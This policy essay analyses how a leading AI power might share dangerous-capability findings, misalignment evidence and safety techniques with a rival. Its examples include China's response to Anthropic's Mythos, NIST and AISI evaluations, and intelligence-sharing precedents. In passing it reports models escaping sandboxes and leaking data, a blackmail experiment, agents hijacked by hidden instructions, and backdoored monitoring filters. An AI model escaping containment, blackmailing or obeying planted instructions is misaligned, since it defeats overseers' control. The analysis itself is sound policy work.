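A tool that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. A government that learns its rival has one may want its own, if only to find the flaws in its own banks and power stations before the rival does. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, made this argument in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), he warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable.

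Zhou also wanted the ability as a deterrent. In The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he compares Mythos's skills to nuclear weapons and says there has never been a nuclear war because both sides had the bomb. The comparison is weak. A missile remains a threat after the enemy learns about it, but a state cannot easily deter an attack with a particular software flaw, because revealing the flaw would help the enemy fix it.

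The defensive argument is more convincing. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Mythos had found serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies also use. Companies with access to the model could use it to repair their systems, while Chinese companies had to look for the same flaws themselves. IDC thought this would leave Chinese systems exposed for longer.

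The leader could weaken this motive by sending its rival the fixes along with the evidence. It often would not need to send fixes for open-source software, since anyone can download the corrected version. But fixes for known flaws would not protect China from the next flaw an American model found, so Zhou would presumably still want a Chinese tool.

Building the tool for defence doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. A hospital with fewer software flaws is safer from both runaway American agents and American spies. The risk grows if the rival thinks it needs a much more powerful model to do the work, or if it lets agents attack networks with little supervision to catch up.

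### Whether misalignment findings provoke less

Unlike a capability result, which shows that a system works, a misalignment finding suggests that the system may escape its owner's control. Few governments would see disobedience as a reason to copy a model. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, required no rare skill from the model, so a rival that read about it learned little about how far ahead the Americans were. The rival also learned of no new weapon to seek or fear, though it might have hoped that the problem would delay the Americans.

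This reassurance is weaker when misbehaviour requires skill. During testing, Mythos escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and leaked information onto the open internet. The incident was evidence of misalignment, because Mythos broke its limits, but it also showed that Mythos had the skill to do so.

Chinese commentators seem to have been more interested in Mythos's abilities than in its escape. The reactions that ChinaTalk translated discuss the model's hacking, price and availability, but not the escape. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either against China. The next day, China's internet regulator released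 guidance that listed "loss of control" as a core risk of AI. So part of the Chinese state does take misalignment seriously, although Martin does not connect the guidance to Mythos.

This test is imperfect because Anthropic's announcement was mostly about hacking, with the escape only a small part. But it suggests that misalignment findings provoke a rival less than capability findings do only when the misbehaviour doesn't demonstrate impressive capabilities. If a finding shows both misalignment and a dangerous capability, the rival's security services are likely to treat it as a capability result.

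Findings about the rival's own models should be the least likely to make it speed up. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials can learn from both findings that Chinese models misbehave, but they learn nothing about America's best systems. That advantage disappears if the testers add a comparison with an American model, as Anthropic did when it published the scores of GLM-5.3 and Mythos together.

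### What China did after Mythos

360 presented its answer to Mythos on 24 June 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It has two tools. Tulongfeng, which Zhou called "China's version of Mythos", searches for software flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence. 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify these claims. Zhou estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability and said that China could not risk waiting for them to catch up, so his company combined existing models with human expertise, records of known flaws and automated tools.

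ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an alliance in which eight universities train cyber specialists with Huawei, Alibaba and the security company QiAnXin. It presents the alliance as part of a response to Mythos but quotes no organiser who says so, and China would benefit from cyber training anyway.

Jie Tang, a founder of Z.AI, predicted in June that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on Anthropic's test of how well models write attacks, but NIST placed it about four months behind the leading American systems.

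Chinese companies have shown some restraint too. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety tests. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were releasing models with weaker offensive abilities. In October, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies had to begin registering planned exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final.

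These measures limit what foreigners can obtain, but they don't show that China has stopped building such tools for itself. Charles Li, an analyst at the research organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view might restrict exports while encouraging development at home. Outsiders might not notice, since a company can remove an ability from the model it releases and keep the stronger version.

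Zhou's speech is the best evidence that Anthropic's published results influenced any of this. He named Mythos and used its reported abilities to argue that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". But he sells cybersecurity, so he benefits when people are alarmed. He also objected to Washington's June order that Anthropic stop exporting a less powerful version of Mythos, which he took as proof that the United States wanted a monopoly. It is hard to separate his anger at being shut out from his reaction to the results.

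GLM-5.3 is even weaker evidence that the results sped China up, because Z.AI was already competing to build better models, and models can get better at hacking as they improve generally. Showing a speedup would require finding money, staff or computing power that moved to hacking after April and would otherwise have gone elsewhere. 360 responded quickly, which suggests that some of the work was already under way.

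## Credibility: why a rival might not believe the evidence

Zhou Hongyi took Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously enough to build a Chinese counterpart. Chinese officials have more reason to doubt an American warning that AI is too dangerous to rush, because the United States would gain if China slowed down. The leading country therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and a rival that knows this may discount even an honest warning.

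Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development ran into this problem. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (Exame, 2026) reports that he expected a set of such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. The Chinese commerce ministry responded that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony" and that the essay confirmed it. Amodei may well believe everything he wrote about the danger, but Chinese readers could not tell from the text, because someone who cared only about the American lead could have written much the same essay.

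### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. They find that the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and that messages can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

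Suppose the danger of a new system could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the leader knows the figure. The rival wants its caution to equal the danger, while the leader wants it 10 points higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rival's caution and the level that side wants. If the rival believed exact figures, the leader would add 10 to all of them. At best, the leader can send two believable messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and the rival responds with a caution of 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the leader wants a caution of 40, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying.

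If the leader wanted only 5 extra points of caution, it could make three ranges believable. If it wanted 25 or more, the rival would learn nothing from its statements. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China are between these extremes. Neither wants a shared disaster, but each would like the other to be more careful than the other would choose to be. Words alone should therefore convey least between bitter enemies, who most want each other to slow down.

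### What a test adds

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular danger is real. If they believe Washington would announce the danger whether or not it existed, the announcement leaves their estimate at 30 per cent.

Now suppose the officials can run a test themselves. It detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no danger. In 100 cases like this one, the danger would be real in 30, and the test would catch 27 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 7 of the other 70. So 27 of the 34 alarms would be real, and a positive result should raise the officials' estimate to about 79 per cent. A negative result should lower it to about 5 per cent.

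The same positive result is much weaker evidence if the leader merely reports it. The table shows how the officials' estimate should change in several situations.

| What the rival learns | Its estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| The leader makes a claim it would make either way | 30% |
| The rival's own test is positive | 79% |
| The leader reports a positive test, but would also report half its negative tests as positive | 43% |
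| The leader ran ten separate tests and reveals only that at least one was positive | 40% |

Nobody has lied in the last row, but ten tests of a harmless system have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A leader that runs enough tests can therefore usually find something alarming to show its rival.

Even a test the rival runs itself may not persuade officials who start out very sceptical. If they put the chance of danger at 5 per cent, a positive result raises it only to 32 per cent. Some Chinese officials may start that low for reasons unrelated to American motives. According to Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, many in China think the state can keep control of AI as it did of the internet. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, adds that Chinese companies, and apparently policymakers too, think rapid AI self-improvement is a long way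 off.

Chinese leaders do not dismiss the danger altogether. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. American evidence therefore has to show that the danger is close, or that it would defeat the controls the Chinese state relies on, rather than just that losing control is possible in principle.

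### Silence and selected evidence

A leader is easier to believe if it can hide results but cannot falsify them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman in this position. The buyer can verify whatever the salesman shows and can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom finds that the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

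The reasoning also works for a leader that wants to alarm its rival. Suppose a test result can be anywhere from 1, which is reassuring, to 5, which is terrifying. A leader with a 5 will show it. The rival then knows that silence means 4 or less, so a leader with a 4 will also show its result to keep the rival from assuming a lower one. This continues down the scale until only a leader with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its result. A rational rival should therefore treat silence as a sign that the result was reassuring.

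In practice, that inference could be badly wrong. The rival often doesn't know which tests the leader has run, especially when the results are classified. The leader may also keep quiet about an alarming result, because publishing it would show how well its model can attack a network or would encourage others to build the same thing. So silence could mean there was no test, the result was reassuring, or the result was too dangerous to publish.

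Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the evidence. The salesman shows him the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable piece he has seen. If the leader ran 20 tests and shared the three most alarming, the rival should assume that the other 17 were no more alarming than the mildest of the three, but it can do this only if it knows that there were 20. A leader that wants to be believed should therefore publish the list of tests before running them, and then report all the results.

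### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has published tests of Chinese models, which are easier for China to check than tests of secret American ones. In September 2025 NIST released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, its AI testing centre's assessment of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

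These results could help DeepSeek make its products safer. But the announcement also covered performance, price and popularity, and it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could reasonably read it as an advertisement. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, has since cited the finding that agents were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions as evidence that Chinese AI threatens American national security.

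Lutnick's motive does not make the 94 per cent figure wrong. DeepSeek's models are available to download, so its engineers could repeat the test, although they would need the exact requests and scoring rules to do so properly. They could also fix the fault quietly while their government denounced the report, so a public rejection of American evidence doesn't show that nobody believed it.

NIST made a later assessment more convincing. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months, but DeepSeek, like Milgrom's salesman, had chosen which tests to report. NIST said it chose its tests before seeing any results. It also reported that the Chinese model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, which an agency interested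 only in promoting American products might have left out.

Some of the tests behind the eight-month estimate are not public. This prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking the scores.

### Letting the rival see for itself

The rival needs the test method to reproduce a finding on its own models, and releasing the method may reveal other things about the leader. The rival also needs a model capable enough to show the danger. Chinese researchers can study the behaviour on their own computers if it appears in models that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not if it appears only in the leader's unreleased systems.

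The rival may suspect that the test is rigged, for example because its instructions push almost any model into misbehaving. The rival can check by running the test on simple models that it has good reason to think harmless and seeing how often the test raises a false alarm. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent instead of 10 would reduce the estimate after a positive result from 79 to 44 per cent. Improving the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent would raise the estimate only from 79 to 81 per cent.

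Two governments that disagree about a danger can both have reason to want a good test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that, roughly speaking, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose American officials put the chance of a danger at 80 per cent and Chinese officials put it at 30. Given the test described earlier, the Americans would expect the Chinese estimate to rise to about 60 per cent on average, and the Chinese would expect the American estimate to fall to about 53.

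Joint testing would let both sides agree on the method before either knew the result. If the leader refused to give Chinese testers access to its best model, they could use a downloadable one. Something similar happened even during the Cold War, when the Soviet climate modeller Vladimir Alexandrov studied nuclear winter on American supercomputers.

Officials can learn from such meetings even if they do not believe each other. As Sheehan points out, an American cannot simply accept a Chinese official's assurance that his government is testing for a danger, but detailed conversation often shows whether the official has thought seriously about it. A Chinese official could learn the same by questioning an American who claimed to have found a danger.

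An outside evaluator is useful only if the rival considers it independent. Britain is an American ally, so Beijing may not trust its AI Security Institute much more than it trusts NIST. The institute's findings would be more credible if it had also published embarrassing results about American models. A scientific panel with Chinese and American members would be harder to dismiss. However, it would need access to unpublished results, and newer models might replace the ones it examined before its members agreed on a report.

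### Pausing as proof

The leader can also act on its own warning. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a sender who can publicly waste money may be able to convey more than one who can only talk. A pause in AI development could work similarly, because it gives up time and revenue. A leader that believes in the danger loses less by pausing, since it also avoids a possible disaster. But the sacrifice has to be large enough to deter a bluff. If stopping for two weeks could persuade China to stop for six months, an American leader that saw no danger might still think it worthwhile.

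OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is weak evidence by this standard. For two weeks, the company halted one kind of training on models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. But it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause evidently did not keep new products off the market for long.

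OpenAI's September pause is a better signal. The company stopped training its most powerful models after tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models did things that outside experts considered problematic. A spokesperson told Axios that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards, Vedomosti reports. A company that did not believe in the danger would have found it hard to justify a pause with no fixed end, but a competitor in Beijing could not see whether OpenAI had actually stopped training.

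Anthropic's slowdown is harder for outsiders to assess. In mid-September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal as saying that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. By December, both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Unless outsiders can learn what Anthropic stopped and for how long, Amodei's statement is weak evidence, because he could have made it without slowing down. Holding back Mythos was easier to observe and presumably cost the company sales, but it was not a pause in development.

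Chinese observers can also attribute the pauses to commercial motives rather than danger. Both companies had filed confidentially to go public, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. The newspaper listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including one worth $45 billion, and argued that a company that wanted to slow down would behave differently. Global Times is state-run and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The deals are also weaker evidence than the newspaper suggests, because Anthropic needs computing power to serve customers as well as to train new models.

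Some of the same doubts exist in the West. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, notes that large developers may benefit financially from making their systems' risks seem more serious. Altman himself has acknowledged that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue that a few companies should control the technology.

These suspicions can remove most of a pause's value as evidence. Suppose Chinese officials again start with a 30 per cent estimate that the danger is real, and think OpenAI would pause 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. Seeing the pause should raise their estimate to 56 per cent. If they instead think commercial motives would lead OpenAI to pause half the time even without a danger, the pause should raise their estimate to only 34 per cent.

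A company's pause is also not American government policy. In the week of Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argued that the calls to slow down and the refusals to stop both served to contain China. Officials who really reason this way will learn nothing from a pause, since they would have reached the same conclusion without one.

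The pauses had not persuaded two senior Chinese AI figures by December. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Neither denied that AI could be dangerous. Gao supported restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and Gong called for mandatory incident reporting.

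### Sullivan and the suspected trap

Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. This suggests that the request accompanying a warning may matter as much as the evidence behind it. His remark is one American's impression of what Chinese officials thought. But the suspicion had some basis, because Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking to discuss safety in Geneva. The reaction to Amodei's essay two years later is also consistent with what Sullivan described.

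Americans also suspect traps. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions that Washington later regrets. In *Red Lines*, Remler argues that Beijing avoids defining "AI safety" for foreign audiences in order to hide the term's authoritarian meaning. If China warned Washington about a dangerous model, American officials would probably ask what China wanted in return.

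Sullivan was talking about proposed limits, not test results, so the leader may be more believable if it shares a result without asking the rival to do anything. If it wants to propose a limit, it could start with one that binds its own companies and puts them at some disadvantage. Following Sheehan's advice to keep bargaining over chip controls out of safety talks would also help, because Chinese officials would have less reason to treat each finding as the start of a negotiation. Some would still suspect a trap, because a rival that slowed down voluntarily would fall behind just as surely as one that had signed an agreement.

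### Whether a rival would trust a safety technique

A rival needs less trust in the leader to use a safety technique than to believe evidence of danger. Chinese engineers can apply a new training method to one of two identical models and compare the results. If the method reduces deception without making the model worse, they can keep it, whatever the Americans' reasons for sharing it. Sheehan observes that Chinese AI policy experts readily adapt good American ideas despite the two countries' different political systems, so a method's American origin need not rule it out.

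Sabotage is a bigger worry with techniques than with evidence, because a technique becomes part of the rival's own system. The leader could hide a backdoor in monitoring software, or supply a filter that failed when given a secret phrase. If one request in a million triggered the fault, 10,000 random test requests would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Remler warns that Chinese models may carry security vulnerabilities into foreign systems, and Beijing has just as much reason to fear American software.

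This danger depends on how the leader shares the technique. The leader could hide a fault in finished software or a trained model. It would be much harder to hide one in a short written description, because Chinese engineers would write their own code and could understand each step. They might still suspect the Americans of knowingly recommending a slow or ineffective method, but they could test for that. They would probably be more confident if American companies used the same method in the products they sell.

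## Intelligence costs: what each kind of sharing reveals

If Chinese engineers received an American safety technique, they would check it for hidden faults, while Chinese intelligence analysts would study the same document for what it showed about American AI. The intelligence cost of a disclosure is whatever it lets the rival infer about the leader's abilities, methods, weaknesses or sources. The rival can make these inferences even if it ignores the warning or never uses the technique.

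Sharing information that the rival already has, such as Anthropic's published blackmail experiment, reveals nothing new. Attacks can also make it pointless to keep a capability secret. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of someone using AI to find an unknown software flaw and then exploit it in a real attack. After that, a government revealed little by admitting that leading models could do such things. If Chinese developers are distilling American models, as the White House has alleged, they already have a good idea of what the released ones can do.

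### What an analyst could learn from each item

A dangerous-capability result shows how advanced the leader's models are. With enough detail, it also shows how much the leader spends on each test and how good its testers are at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The testers' methods may be more useful to the rival than the score, because the rival could use them to get more out of models it already has.

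Misalignment findings can reveal how the leader trains its models and where those models are weak. Suppose American testers find that a model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and an American government department uses that model to summarise foreign news. Until someone fixes the fault, a Chinese agency that knew about it could plant instructions on the pages the department reads.

A rival's analyst can learn from an incident report about the people and software that were supposed to prevent the incident. If an agent spent four days in an outside computer before anyone noticed, the analyst can infer that the leader's monitoring can miss an intruder for at least that long. A safety technique reveals design and training know-how. It may also reveal what worries the leader's experts, since a filter for requests about biological weapons has to single out the steps they consider most important.

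The leader may also have evidence about the rival's own systems. If it warns Beijing about a model that only 30 people in one Chinese laboratory have used, Chinese counterintelligence officers will want to know which of the 30 talked, or whose computer the Americans hacked.

| What the leader shares | What the rival's analyst could learn | How long it stays valuable | What redaction can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
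| Dangerous-capability result | The leader's level, spending per test and elicitation skill | Weeks or months for the score, longer for the methods | Prompts, tools, budget and logs, but not the level itself |
| Misalignment finding | Training details, and flaws to exploit in systems still in use | Until the leader fixes or retires the model | The inputs that set off the behaviour, though the rival then can't repeat the test |
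| Incident report | Gaps in security and monitoring | Until the leader closes the gaps | Network details, exact times and detection methods |
| Safety technique | Design and training know-how | Until the rival would have found it anyway, perhaps months or years | Very little without making the technique useless |
| Evidence about the rival's own systems | How the leader obtained it | As long as the source would have kept working | Any mention of the source, though the rival may still work it out |

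The durations are rough judgements. Redaction is less reliable than the last column suggests, because an analyst can combine a redacted report with other documents. Leaving out the date of an incident doesn't hide much if the company announced an unexplained shutdown in the same week.

Two governments can agree beforehand on how much detail each may see. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knew roughly what the others could see. A comparable rule for AI might let governments share success rates and numbers of attempts but not logs.

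### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Mythos could take over a simulated company network. The exercise, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

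AISI also published enough for an analyst to estimate what such an attack costs. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a million tokens cost $10 (an assumed price), an attempt would cost at most $1,000, or about $3,300 per success, counting failed attempts. AISI found that performance was still improving at that token limit, so a Chinese analyst would expect a government that spent more to get better results from the same model.

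An analyst can calculate how far the failed attempts got on average, which AISI did not state. The ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total, and the three successful ones account for 96, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Mythos may often have got stuck at some obstacle partway through and usually finished when it got past it. AISI also plotted the models' progress against tokens used and marked the main milestones, which would help an analyst guess where the obstacle was.

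The public version also describes the model's limits. AISI told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Mythos also failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the exercise did not test what it could do to the equipment itself. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

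A fuller private version might report 100 attempts. If 30 succeeded, the plausible range for the success rate would narrow to between about 21 and 40 per cent, which would help Chinese officials judge the danger and reveal little else. The complete logs would reveal far more, including which weaknesses Mythos exploited, how it recovered from mistakes, what instructions and software the testers gave it, and where it failed. A Chinese developer could use successful logs as training examples for its own model.

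The most sensitive evidence to add would be results from tests against real defences. AISI plans exercises with active monitoring and people responding to the attack as it happens. The results would be better evidence of danger, because they would answer the objection that Mythos had beaten an undefended network. But a hostile reader would also learn which defences AI can get past. If hospitals and ministries used the same defences, sharing this evidence would do more damage than sharing most safety techniques.

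The US government could not make this decision alone, because a British agency had tested an American company's model. But the published result was already available in Beijing, so an American official could have handed it over without giving away any intelligence.

The score lost much of its value within about a month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the original. That improvement could be luck, but the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" three times, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos score on "The Last Ones". By then, an analyst who knew only the April score would have underestimated the best American models.

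The leader can reveal less about its current capabilities by waiting before it shares evidence, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it published the estimate in May. At that rate, models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months and almost 6 times as long after a year. A short delay therefore partly hides the leader's current level, but it also gives the rival less time to respond to the danger.

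AISI's method for measuring this trend also understates what the models can do. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple supporting software. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. A government that shared only the limited scores would reveal little about its elicitation skill. But officials who did not know about the limit would underestimate the danger that the scores were meant to warn them about.

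Sharing a result from a classified test, such as the one planned under the June executive order, could also help reveal the test's pass mark, which is secret too. If Washington told Beijing that a model had crossed that mark, Chinese analysts could test comparable models and begin to work out where it was.

### Warning Moscow about the concert hall

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn people without revealing how they know about a threat. In the United States, they follow *Duty to Warn*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victim is American. The agency writes a "tearline", a version of the warning without anything that would identify its sources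 or methods. It can deliver the warning anonymously if there is no other way to protect those sources or methods.

An agency can waive the duty to warn if the victim already knows of the threat or if a warning would put a source in too much danger. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a useful warning, and a different officer should decide on any waiver. If no reason for a waiver applies, the agency should give a warning in doubtful cases. The directive covers threats directed at particular people or places, so it would not require anyone to warn China about a model that might cause an accident. But its procedure could be adapted for AI, with one official judging whether the evidence was good and another whether sharing it would do too much harm. An agency could not withhold a result just because nobody had made a decision.

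On 6 March 2024 the United States warned Russia that Islamic State was planning an attack and named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue, as a possible target, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. The next day the US embassy publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. Gunmen attacked the hall on 22 March and killed more than 140 people. The White House said afterwards that it had shared its information under the duty to warn, DW reports.

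The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Sergei Naryshkin, complained that the warning had been "too general" to identify the attackers. That is compatible with the American account, because a warning can name a building without naming the attackers. Antiwar.com's *US Didn’t Give Russia All the Information It Had About Moscow Terrorist Plot* says the New York Times reported that American officials had shared nothing about the plot "beyond what was necessary", for fear of exposing sources or methods. A Kremlin spokesman cast doubt on the Times report.

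The warning may have prevented another attack. One American official told the Washington Post that it also covered a plan to attack a synagogue. The day after Moscow received it, Russia's security service announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a synagogue in Moscow, though the service may have had its own information. Staff at the concert hall described stricter checks after the warning, but some American officials guessed that the Russians had relaxed when nothing happened in the following days.

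A sanitized warning works best when the recipient can act without knowing the source. Russian police could have guarded the hall without learning how the Americans had heard of the plot. A warning about AI can sometimes be as simple as "disconnect this version of this program from your power stations". But a claim that a whole class of models is dangerous is hard to believe if the test method has been removed.

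Safety techniques are harder to sanitize than evidence of danger, because the method is the useful part. The closest a sender can come is to give an instruction without the reasons behind it. An American engineer could advise a Chinese counterpart to keep agents away from a certain kind of file without saying which experiments showed the need for this. The Chinese engineer would then have to decide whether to accept a restriction that made the product worse for no stated reason.

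The leader may also get the blame for a danger it reports. Three days before the Crocus City Hall attack, President Putin called the American warnings "outright blackmail". Afterwards, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024), the Kremlin treated Washington's sharing of intelligence as proof that Washington was involved. If an American official warned China of an AI-driven cyberattack and the attack then happened, some people in Beijing would probably ask how the official had known. But Putin had earlier thanked the United States for information that helped stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019.

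### Troop intelligence passed from Beijing to Moscow

In November 2021 White House officials told China's ambassador, Qin Gang, what American intelligence had detected around Ukraine, including Russian armoured units gradually encircling the country. They hoped Beijing would persuade Moscow not to invade. American officials held about half a dozen such meetings over three months, and each time the Chinese replied that they did not expect an invasion. This account comes from *U.S. officials repeatedly urged China to help avert war in Ukraine*, a New York Times report based on interviews with unnamed American officials and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

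After a meeting in December, the Americans obtained intelligence that Beijing had passed their information to Moscow and had told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord. Fromer's *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion* cites an unnamed source who gave the same account, but that source may be one of the same officials. Cyprus Mail's *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics* (2022) reports that American officials confirmed giving the intelligence to senior Chinese officials. The evidence that China passed the intelligence on is therefore weaker than the evidence that the United States shared it.

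The disclosure probably did little harm even if the claim is true. CIA director William Burns had flown to Moscow on 2 November, before the first of these meetings with Qin, and confronted the Russians with the same information. Russia also already knew the positions of its own tanks, but it could have learned from China how Washington was using the intelligence and what the Americans were telling Beijing.

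The later press reports may have revealed more than the meetings did. The Japan Times (2022) printed the account on 26 February, two days after the invasion began. Chinese officials could then read that American intelligence had learned what China told Russia in private, which gave them good reason to look for the leak. A government that shares evidence carefully can still expose a source when its officials tell journalists why the sharing failed.

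The leader should assume that whatever it tells one rival may reach others. It might accept China learning about a fault in an American model but not want Russia to know how to exploit it. Safety techniques can spread too, and sometimes that would be welcome, since a method that stops agents escaping from their test environment is also useful in Russia. But if the technique also makes models more capable, sharing it could improve the models of a country the leader never meant to help.

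### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

American agencies sometimes find software flaws that the makers do not know about. They can keep a flaw secret and use it for spying, or tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where they weigh the competing interests, or "equities", of different parts of the government. Publishing the fix protects Americans, but it also protects the foreign computers that American spies wanted to enter.

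According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. It had reviewed 29 of them for the first time that year, and the other 10 were earlier cases that officials had reconsidered. The government did not know how many of the 39 the makers had since fixed.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the 39 flaws the U.S. government disclosed in 2023 are a large share of those it reviewed. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the number submitted for review is in a separate classified report. Loopholes also let the government keep some flaws out of the review process altogether.

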